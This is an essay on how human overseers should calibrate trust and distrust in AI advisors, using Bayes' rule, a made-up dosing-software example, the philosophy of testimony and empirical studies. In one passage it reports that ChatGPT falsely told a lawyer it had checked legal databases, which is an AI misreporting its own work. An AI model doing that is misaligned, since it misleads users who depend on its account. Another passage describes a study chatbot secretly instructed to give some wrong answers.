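# When to distrust an AI advisor, and what justifies the distrust

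## What it means to trust, distrust and be justified

An AI advisor is an AI system whose statements a person uses as a reason to believe or do something. Doctors consult such systems about diagnoses, loan officers about credit risk, and programmers about code. In many of these settings a human, the overseer, still makes the decision and answers for the result. The overseer usually cannot check the advice in full, because that would take about as long as doing the work without the advisor. The overseer must therefore decide how much to believe the advice, and on what grounds. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on trusting machines too much or too little back to the 1980s, when it concerned early computer decision aids and the control of nuclear power plants. Philosophers have worked far longer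 on the related question of when to believe what other people say.

### The dosing-software case

In an invented example, a hospital runs software that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. Programmers change the software often, and a reviewer must approve each change before it reaches the wards. She asks an AI advisor about every change, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe". All the numbers in the example are also invented.

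Suppose that 90% of the changes are safe. The advisor answers "safe" for 98% of the safe changes and for 30% of the unsafe ones. Over 1,000 changes, that gives:

| | Advisor answers "safe" | Advisor answers "unsafe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is safe | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Change is unsafe | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

The advisor is right 952 times in 1,000, or about 95% of the time. But when the reviewer looks at a change the advisor has just passed, she needs to know how often such changes turn out to be unsafe, which is 30 times in 912, or 3.3%.

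Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result and shows where it comes from. In odds form it reads:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Here the claim is "this change is safe" and the sign is the advisor's answer of "safe", so the ratio is 0.98 / 0.30, or about 3.3. Before the reviewer asks, the odds are 9 to 1 that the change is safe. An answer of "safe" multiplies those odds by this ratio, raising them to about 29 to 1, which is the same 3.3% risk.

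The advisor's "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, which is fairly weak evidence. Most of the reviewer's confidence comes from the programmers, who write safe changes nine times out of ten, and the advisor's answer only cuts the remaining risk from 10% to about 3%. The answer "unsafe" is much stronger evidence. It appears for 70% of unsafe changes and 2% of safe ones, a ratio of 35, and it raises the chance that a change is unsafe from 10% to about 80%. A reviewer should therefore treat the two answers quite differently, but the advisor's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Accuracy can also be high when the answers provide no evidence. An advisor that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Nor does overall accuracy show how the remaining risk depends on the share of unsafe changes. If a rushed release raised that share to 30%,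 the same advisor's "safe" would leave a risk of almost 12%.

Whether 3.3% is low enough to approve a change depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation also takes the 98% and the 30% as given. A real reviewer first has to obtain those figures, and her trust can be no better justified than her reasons for believing them.

### Reliance, trust, distrust and vigilance

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. The reviewer relies on the advisor when she approves a change because of its answer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In this account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A reviewer with forty changes in the queue may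 approve them on the advisor's word while having little trust in it.

Much research blurs this distinction. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that software-engineering studies of AI assistants tend to equate trust with the share of generated code that developers accept. The paper points out that many developers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy. An acceptance rate alone also doesn't show which acceptances made sense.

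Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. The usual example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is that a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, while a friend who breaks a promise betrays someone. On that view, it is an open question whether anyone can trust software, and Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the positions on either side in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. The reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her patients face the same risk from a wrong dose whether or not the advisor could betray her, and Lee and See's definition covers what she has to decide.

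Distrust is a refusal to depend on a source because one believes it may fail or mislead. Two other states look similar from outside but lack that belief. On the day a hospital installs an AI advisor, a reviewer may have no view of it, so she lacks trust in it without distrusting it. Or she may think well of the advisor but still do her checks by hand because a regulation requires it, in which case she does not rely on it but does not distrust it either.

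Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what the machine can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. Most later writers use the word in a sense that allows distrust to be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as fairly uncontroversial that nobody can both trust and distrust the same advisor about the same matter. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to conflict with this. In the study, 1,485 people observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them on a widely used trust questionnaire. The ratings fitted two separate factors rather than a single scale running from distrust to trust. However, the distrust factor consists of the negatively worded questions, so some of the split may come from the wording. People can also trust an advisor on one task and distrust it on another.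 *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) recommends trusting a system on the work it was built for and distrusting it outside that scope. For example, the reviewer might trust the advisor on unit conversions and distrust it on doses for premature babies. This is consistent with the philosophers' claim because those are two different matters.

Epistemic vigilance means monitoring what one is told, and who tells it, for error and deception. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that it is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going, and pay more attention when someone lurches. Some philosophers see a tension here, since a person who monitors another closely enough no longer seems to trust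 them. That may be true between friends, but the street is a better model for an overseer, who has to decide how closely to watch. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) proposes scrutinizing claims in proportion to how unreliable they are likely to be.

### Trust in a contract

"Do you trust the advisor?" is too vague to answer well. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) makes the question precise by tying trust to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects of the system. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to that contract if she believes it trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She distrusts it if she believes it untrustworthy and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it. Trust requires risk, so a pharmacist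 who recalculated every dose from scratch anyway would not be trusting the advisor, because a mistaken approval would put nobody at risk.

The hospital might have either of two contracts in mind. The first is that no more than 4% of the changes the advisor passes are unsafe, and the second is that the advisor catches every unsafe change. With the figures above, the advisor meets the first but not the second, because it misses 30 of every 100 unsafe changes. A reviewer can sensibly trust it on the first and distrust it on the second. The context is also part of the contract. During the rushed release, when 30% of changes are unsafe, the advisor fails the first contract too.

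Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether changing the system's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change the trust. If it couldn't, the trust is unwarranted, even when the system happens to be trustworthy.

Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often come together, because a large budget pays for both, so a user who trusts the model because of its interface may be right more often than not. But that trust would stay the same if the model got much worse and the interface didn't change. They cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They also describe an experiment that the definition suggests, in which researchers measure a user's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure the trust again.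 The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how reliable the advisor is, whatever the reason for the match. Many authors treat calibrated trust as the same thing as warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues say that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, Scharowski and colleagues use one term to explain the other, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give "appropriate, calibrated or warranted" trust a single definition. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers, found that such terms were used loosely and with overlapping meanings, and concluded that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

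They are right to keep the ideas apart, as a variation on the case shows. Two overseers, Owen and Ruth, work at different hospitals and use the same advisor, a simpler one than the reviewer's, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. Both expect it to be right nine times in ten, Owen because it comes from a famous company and Ruth because she ran it on several hundred past changes whose safety her hospital had since established. At this point both are perfectly calibrated, and a study that compared their trust with the advisor's reliability would give them the same score.

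Then the company releases an update that saves computing power but lowers accuracy to 70%. The logo is the same, so Owen still expects 90%. He now believes 20 answers in every 100 that he should not, and he can't discover this by looking at the logo. Ruth reruns her tests on the new version and lowers her estimate to about 70%. If the update had raised accuracy to 97%, Owen would have missed that too and wasted effort checking good advice.

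Ruth's trust tracks the advisor's reliability only for as long as she keeps testing, and only if her test cases resemble the changes she will face. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust of this kind as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. If she tests only once, she is no better placed than Owen from the next update onwards. Her trust can also be warranted but slightly wrong. If she had tested the advisor on only 50 changes, she might well have seen 43 right answers and estimated its accuracy at 86% when the true rate was 90%.

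Owen's position has some merit. A company's reputation suffers when its products fail often enough, so trust in a brand does respond to quality, though slowly and imprecisely. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer out of their model because they consider it indirect trust between people, so applying their test to Owen extends it beyond their own use. The test still identifies the flaw in his position, which is that the advisor can be much worse for a long time before he notices.

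People also use "justified" for both ideas, but it has its own meaning. Philosophers, as Baltes and colleagues explain, call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Trust can be either one without the other. Someone may trust an advisor the right amount by luck, or she may rely on careful performance reports that, unknown to her, somebody has forged. Her trust in the second case is reasonable, but it is not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the forged figures would stay the same whatever happened to the advisor. An overseer responsible for patients has reason to want more than blameless trust, and needs evidence that would look different if the advisor were bad.

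Benk and Sokol raise an objection to the idea of calibration. To say that trust matches reliability, someone must know which answers were correct, and the standard of correctness must not change. They imagine a hiker whose AI tool correctly picks the shorter of two paths. The path has no trees, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool was reliable about distance, but distance was not what mattered most. The dosing case has the same weakness. Ruth can test whether the advisor notices code that departs from the specification, but she cannot easily test whether it would notice that the specification is a bad one for patients with failing kidneys. This seems more a reason to write the contract narrowly and remember what it leaves out than to give up on measured trust.

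### Reasons to stop believing, and reasons to distrust

Even a well-tested advisor gives some answers that the overseer should not accept. Philosophers use the word "defeater" for a reason that takes away the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, following the philosopher John Pollock, separates two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the advisor calls a code change safe, but a trial run of the new code then produces a dose outside the usual range. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds for the belief are a poor guide to whether it is true. Suppose the reviewer discovers that the advisor received last month's version of the file. This gives her no reason to think the change is unsafe, but the advisor's "safe" is no longer evidence about it.

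In terms of Bayes' rule, the undercutting defeater sets the advisor's likelihood ratio back to 1, so the risk returns to 10%, where it was before she asked. A reviewer who concludes from the wrong-file discovery that the change is dangerous has overreacted. A rebutting defeater has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose odd doses turn up in trial runs of 60% of unsafe changes and 1% of safe ones, independently of the advisor's mistakes. Then the odd dose raises the risk from 3.3% to about 67%. The advisor's "safe" still lowers the risk a little, but if the reviewer also finds out about the wrong file, it no longer does, and the risk is about 87%.

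Distrust needs grounds just as trust does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers have given much less attention to "Ought I to distrust?" than to the matching question about trust, presumably because they think misplaced trust does more harm. Distrust also gets less attention in research on AI. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure it. Yet misplaced distrust also does harm, for example when people lose knowledge that the source could have supplied. A reviewer who ignores the advisor on principle either approves changes at a 10% risk when she could have had 3.3%, or delays hundreds of safe changes while she checks every change by hand.

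Jacovi and colleagues' test also applies to distrust, which is warranted when the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Someone who rejects every AI product on sight fails the test for the same reason as Owen, since no improvement in the advisor would change their mind. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes knee-jerk rejection from reasonable mistrust, and counts a poor track record, repeated biases and opaque training data among the good reasons for withholding deference. A poor track record is a stronger reason for distrust than opaque training data, because it supports the belief that the advisor will fail. Opaque training data mostly means that the overseer does not know whether it will, and on its own that supports withholding trust more than it supports distrust.

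Paaßen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a health insurer uses an AI system to score people's risk of illness and set their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer may still be justified in distrusting it, even if the scores are accurate, because the insurer profits from scores that are too high. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, distrust in the accuracy of an accurate system cannot be warranted. These judgments can both be right, because the insurer's motive gives the customer a real reason for suspicion given what she knows, while warrant also depends on whether the system is in fact accurate. Whether her distrust also tracks the system depends on whether she would give it up if someone without a stake in the premiums showed her that the scores were sound.

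## Should an AI's word be believed by default?

When a hospital first installs an AI advisor, the hospital's reviewer has no record of the advisor's answers. The advisor says the first change is safe, and nothing about the answer looks odd. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a hearer in roughly this position may believe, though they had human speakers in mind. They use "testimony" for any telling from which a hearer may form a belief, including a stranger's directions to a hotel as well as evidence in court.

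### Hume, Reid and their successors

David Hume argued in 1748 that people are right to believe testimony only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers now call this view reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Thomas Reid objected that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood, whereas small children believe nearly everything and become more careful with experience. He concluded that people are naturally disposed to believe what they hear and to tell the truth. On this anti-reductionist view, people may believe what they are told unless they have a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim or the speaker's reliability.

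Tony Coady is one of two modern philosophers who have tried to support Reid's conclusion by argument alone. He holds that testimony must be generally reliable, because otherwise nobody could interpret it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, an observer can work out what Martians mean only by assuming that the sounds they make around particular things refer to those things. The philosopher Peter Graham replies that people could understand one another well and still be unreliable. He imagines an honest community whose faulty memories or senses give its members mostly false beliefs about anything out of sight. Coady's argument is weaker still for an AI advisor. The reviewer learned English from people, so she could understand every word the advisor produced even if most of its answers were wrong.

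Tyler Burge's acceptance principle entitles a hearer to "accept as true something that is presented as true and that is intelligible", unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that intelligible statements draw on rational abilities and that reason is a guide to truth, so an intelligible statement comes, on the face of it, from a source of truth. Graham notes that Burge prefers "presented as true" to "asserted" because it is broader. The wording may therefore cover an AI's answer, which draws on a great deal of human reasoning. Critics object that a rational source may be working badly, and that Burge's argument would apply equally well in a world where most speakers were wrong. This objection matters more for AI systems than for people, because a system can write fluently about a subject on which it is usually mistaken.

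Elizabeth Fricker thinks that a presumptive right to believe what speakers say makes hearers gullible. She thinks hearers should monitor each speaker for signs of untrustworthiness and have reasons to believe that the speaker is reliable on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this local reductionism. Global reductionism requires only reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. It suits AI poorly because "AI systems are usually right" doesn't distinguish unit conversions from rare drug interactions, just as "people are usually right" doesn't distinguish a friend's taste in music from the same friend's views on quantum mechanics.

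Critics of reductionism usually object that hardly anyone could meet its demands. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, and a tourist has none about the stranger who directs her to her hotel. Coady adds that most apparent checks of testimony rely on more testimony. James Van Cleve replies that he has confirmed thousands of ordinary reports himself, such as that there was beer in the fridge. He argues that his evidence depends on the share of checked reports that proved true, however few of his beliefs he has checked.

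These complaints have much less force against an overseer. Hume's demand may be unfair to a tourist, but a hospital can meet it with reasonable effort by testing an advisor on past changes, as Ruth did, before anyone relies on it.

Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, on which the speaker must be reliable and the hearer needs some positive reason to believe. That reason can be weaker than reductionists require, but it must be strong enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. To support the requirement on the hearer, she imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook with an entry, apparently in English, saying that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the entry, but also no reason to think that the aliens mean by these words what she would, or that they aren't joking. Defenders of Reid simply report a different intuition about the case.

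These views differ less than they seem to when applied to the advisor's first "safe". Burge's principle lets the reviewer believe it unless she has stronger reasons not to, but anyone who has used AI systems knows that they sometimes give wrong answers in a confident tone, and knowing this is already a partial undercutting defeater. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also accept that hearers must stay alert to signs of unreliability. This brings them so close to Fricker that the remaining dispute may be partly about labels. On Lackey's view, the reviewer might meet the condition for hearers by knowing how similar systems have done on similar work, but she cannot tell from her desk whether the advisor meets the condition for speakers.

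Followers of Hume and Burge still disagree about how much an unknown advisor's word is worth, or, in terms of Bayes' rule, what likelihood ratio to give it. A strict follower of Hume would use 1, leaving the risk at 10%. A follower of Burge would use a higher ratio, but the acceptance principle doesn't specify how much higher. If the reviewer assumes the ratio of 3.3 from the earlier example, but the true ratio for this advisor is 1.2, she will think that 3.3% of the changes it passes are unsafe, when the real figure is about 8.5%. Graham accepts that testimony always provides some justification but denies that it always provides enough, and an untested advisor's word seems to warrant no more trust than that. Some justification is enough for relying on a restaurant's opening hours, but an overseer approving drug doses needs evidence about the advisor.

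### Whether people monitor well enough

Part of the dispute is about what hearers do. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people first accept whatever they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. In one of their experiments, participants who thought they were learning Hopi words read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them while they were processing the signal. Distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, as we would expect if acceptance comes first.

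Sperber and colleagues think Gilbert's result depends on the material. Learning that a monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, like "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. A reviewer has good reason to care whether "safe" is false, so Gilbert's result is weak evidence that she will believe it automatically.

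Sperber and colleagues also question the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it, because a hearer must already be watching for such circumstances to notice them. They suggest that two processes may run side by side, one working out what a statement would mean for the hearer if it were true and the other assessing whether to believe it. In their view, this vigilance makes trust possible. A speaker's interests rarely match a hearer's exactly, and a speaker who wants a certain effect does best to say whatever produces it, true or false. If hearers never checked, speakers could easily deceive them, and listening might no longer be worth the risk.

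People seem to be poor at spotting lies. In a 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged correctly about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If that rate held equally for lies and truths, a hearer's impression that a speaker was being honest would have a likelihood ratio of 0.54 / 0.46, or about 1.2. Someone who thought a statement was 90% likely to be true would raise that to about 91% after judging the speaker honest.

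Joseph Shieber and Kourken Michaelian use this evidence to argue against reductionism. If justified belief requires good monitoring and people monitor badly, then people have far less justified belief than we usually suppose. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), Michaelian also argues that testimony is reliable mostly because speakers are honest, and that hearers' vigilance contributes little. The experiments probably understate how effective vigilance can be, since in most of them people judge a stranger from a short statement. Outside the laboratory, hearers can also check facts and remember who misled them. Sperber and colleagues report that even vervet monkeys do not act on alarm calls from an individual that has raised several false alarms.

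If Michaelian is right even in part, hearers owe much of their success with testimony to the people they listen to, and cannot count on the same success with a new kind of speaker. People have several reasons to be honest that an AI advisor may lack. A colleague who gives bad advice loses standing with everyone who finds out, and telling the truth is usually easier than keeping a lie consistent. The advisor loses nothing when a reviewer catches a mistake, and its honesty and competence depend on how its developer trained it. The developer has a reputation to protect, but it rests on a vast number of answers on every subject, so one hospital's bad experience barely affects it. A public correction also reveals little. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developer may have fixed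 only that answer. Users of an AI advisor therefore have to rely on testing for much of the assurance that reputation provides among people.

### Witness or instrument

All this assumes that the advisor's answers count as testimony. Magnus thinks they resemble it only on the surface. On the standard view, a trustworthy witness is competent and sincere. Sincerity requires a speaker who has beliefs and could say something else, and Magnus argues that chatbots do not have beliefs in the usual sense. Other philosophers use terms such as "quasi-testimony" or "technology-based belief" for what people get from chatbots.

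Christopher Green argues that a machine's statements can count as testimony. When a bank's automated voice calls to report suspicious activity on an account, the customer can learn from the message, and she understands and believes it just as she would if a clerk had called. Green sees no reason to put the two calls in separate categories if the content, the customer's experience, the ability she uses and the epistemic status of her belief are all the same. Opponents reply that testimony is a speech act, which a machine without a mind cannot perform.

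Whether an AI's output is called testimony or an instrument reading matters most on the assurance view of testimony. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, which lightens the hearer's burden of checking it. An AI system cannot answer for a wrong dose, so a person reviewing its advice still has just as much to check. On other views, the label matters little. A nurse can rely on a new thermometer if someone has tested it, even though it has no beliefs and no concern for the truth.

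Magnus asks how a user might decide whether to believe a chatbot, and goes through five methods that people use on other unfamiliar sources. One is to rely on an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people write but no separate model of the world. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not access. Expert style is also a poor guide. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.

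Checking whether an answer is plausible only helps a reader reject bad answers. When asked about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a term from a handful of philosophy papers, ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, a mistake that a reader can spot from the thesis's name alone. A plausible answer is harder to judge, because the chatbot doesn't indicate whether it is reporting or guessing.

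Users can also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the user's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument and then go badly wrong on a closely related thesis. The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, helps little, and that a user who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

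Magnus was writing about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Many current systems search databases and run code before they answer, so they can avoid the failure that misled the lawyers. His argument about authority is also too broad, since it would apply equally to a thermometer, which has no model of the world either. The warning about testing on familiar questions holds up better, because it applies to any advisor whose skill is uneven in ways its users cannot predict, whatever its average accuracy.

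He concludes only that the usual methods work poorly on chatbots, and that nobody should trust one without a reason they can explain clearly. He doubts that a measured error rate could be such a reason, because the rate varies with the system, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. That is a good objection to using a single error rate for "ChatGPT", but a much weaker one to using the rate for one version of one advisor answering one kind of question in a fixed form, which is what the hospital needs.

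Another proposal would let users trust first and react to trouble. *Caveat Usor*, a conference abstract, describes trusting an AI system as not questioning its answers, and vigilance as being ready to start questioning them when signs of malfunction appear. Actively searching for such signs would be incompatible with this kind of trust. In the dosing example, though, the advisor passes 30 unsafe changes in every 1,000, and those 30 answers may look exactly like the 882 correct ones, so a reviewer who waits for a warning sign could miss all 30.

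### Reliability as a reason to believe

Reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, offers a different ground for belief. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next will probably be good too.

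Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow and check. If justification required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results. They propose instead that a belief is justified when it results from a reliable simulation, and they call this computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

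- verification and validation, which test whether the program correctly implements its mathematical model and whether its results match the real world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Validating the dosing advisor would mean running tests like Ruth's. Deciding which past changes make a fair comparison is hard, and belongs in a discussion of how to use an advisor's record.

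High accuracy in validation is not always enough to justify believing an AI. Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* discusses a 2016 system that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces, and scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Its makers took this as evidence of a law about the faces of non-criminals. Durán replies that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that the system used no knowledge of either. He therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical soundness: how well a system and its outputs fit established knowledge, and whether they have survived debate among scientists. He also warns that a system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success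 in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario sees a risk of circularity here. If an AI system's predictions are trustworthy because the system is reliable, and "reliable" means that it tends to give trustworthy predictions, the theory explains nothing. The kind of contract described earlier avoids this circularity for the dosing advisor, because the hospital can define a safe change by the doses patients receive, without mentioning trust.

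Ferrario's own theory moves the requirement of reliability from the machine to the person's way of assessing it. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, works with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A credence that a system is trustworthy is "vindicated" if it equals the objective probability that the system is trustworthy at that time. It is justified if it comes from an assessment process that usually produces credences close to that probability:

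|credence − objective probability| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error that one is willing to tolerate.

Suppose a company installs copies of an advisor in 100 hospitals. At first all 100 copies keep their contract, but after a year of changes to local software only 60 do. Take the objective probability that a given copy is trustworthy to be 1 at the start and 0.6 a year later, and set ε at 0.1. A reviewer who goes by the company's name, as Owen does, holds a credence of 0.95 throughout, which is within ε of the objective probability at first but 0.35 away from it a year later. A reviewer who follows the hospitals' published test results and lowers her credence to 0.65 stays within ε. By Ferrario's standard, her credence is justified at both times. Owen's is not justified even at the start, when it was nearly right, because his method doesn't usually give good results. The standard's weak point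 is the objective probability, which Ferrario admits is generally unknown. Researchers would have to estimate it from a system's past failures, retraining and measurements.

### What the overseer must be able to show

Under simple reliabilism, Owen's beliefs could count as justified while his advisor was right 90% of the time, because they came from a fairly reliable process, even though he knew nothing relevant about it. Laurence BonJour objected to this kind of view in 1980 with the example of a clairvoyant whose power is reliable but who has no evidence that it is. BonJour thinks the clairvoyant's beliefs are not justified, and a user whose advisor happens to be good is in the same position. Green answers with the law of fraud, under which a victim who had no particular reason to trust the swindler can still count as having relied on him justifiably. That standard may be fair to victims,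 but a reviewer has to answer to patients for her decisions, and she can cite the advisor's reliability only after it has been shown.

Durán and Formanek partly accept the point. In their theory, a person can gain knowledge from a reliable simulation without first proving that it is reliable, but anyone who calls a method of checking the simulation reliable must give reasons. Owen could not give any, since a famous name is not among their four sources. They acknowledge that each reason depends on further methods that may need defending, and they do not say where the chain ends.

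Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that responsible users need reasons they can access themselves, and that a reliable machine is not enough. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They add that the standard rises with the stakes. A police officer who uses the robot's radiation map in a suspected bomb laboratory needs a higher rate of true beliefs, and a fuller justification, than someone whose mistakes would be harmless. The officer also has to know that the map is designed to show radiation from solid objects and may miss other kinds of contamination.

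Few users can investigate all this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certifiers, who would receive the developer's account of the main design choices and known problems, and would test both the system alone and how people use it. A certificate is itself testimony, so a reviewer who relies on one faces the dispute between Hume and Reid again, this time about trusting people. She is better placed to settle it here because certifiers have ordinary reputations to lose and she can rerun a sample of their tests on her own hospital's past changes.

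## How often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Many overseers have no test results or certificate, so they can only judge the advisor's answer themselves. Researchers usually measure over-reliance (following wrong advice) as the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) as the share of right answers that people reject.

Neither rate means much alone, because anyone can lower one by raising the other. Suppose the dosing reviewer decides to be stricter and sends back one in ten of the changes that the advisor passes, chosen at random. In the invented figures, she would send back about 91 of the 912 changes, stopping 3 of the 30 unsafe ones and needlessly delaying 88 safe ones. Being stricter helps only if she rejects wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice.

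### Advice that is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. Such details rarely appear in text online, so language models tend to invent them. The model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants typed their own answers and could always leave a blank or write that they did not know.

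In Study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

Wrong guesses carried no penalty in those two experiments, so participants had little reason not to guess. The other three therefore paid some participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Studies 3 and 4 reminded people of this rule at every question. Study 4 also displayed the advice automatically.

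| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3 without payment, people working alone got about 40% of the questions wrong, and people with the AI got 87% wrong (both figures are calculated by subtraction). Part of that increase came from questions they would otherwise have left blank. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up answers they would have gotten right.

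In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, people with an AI were more confident but less accurate than people without one. Without payment, people rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average when they had an AI and at 30 when they didn't, although those with the AI were right only 10% of the time.

In Study 3, payment reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.3 of six questions to 4.5, and they got more answers right. They still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, the Study 3 rates would cost a person with the AI about 36 cents over six questions, and a person without it about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken payment's effect on declining, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

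People were no better at ignoring advice they had not requested. Accuracy was slightly lower in Study 4 than in Study 3, perhaps only because everyone in Study 4 saw six pieces of bad advice, while people in Study 3 had asked for about five.

### Advice that is sometimes right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions that made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People can check answers to this kind of puzzle with a little arithmetic, which they couldn't do with the film questions.

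Participants could ignore the chatbot but consulted it on more than half of the trials. When the chatbot was right, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people who had no chatbot, and when it was wrong, they scored 15 points lower. Using it raised their confidence even when it was wrong.

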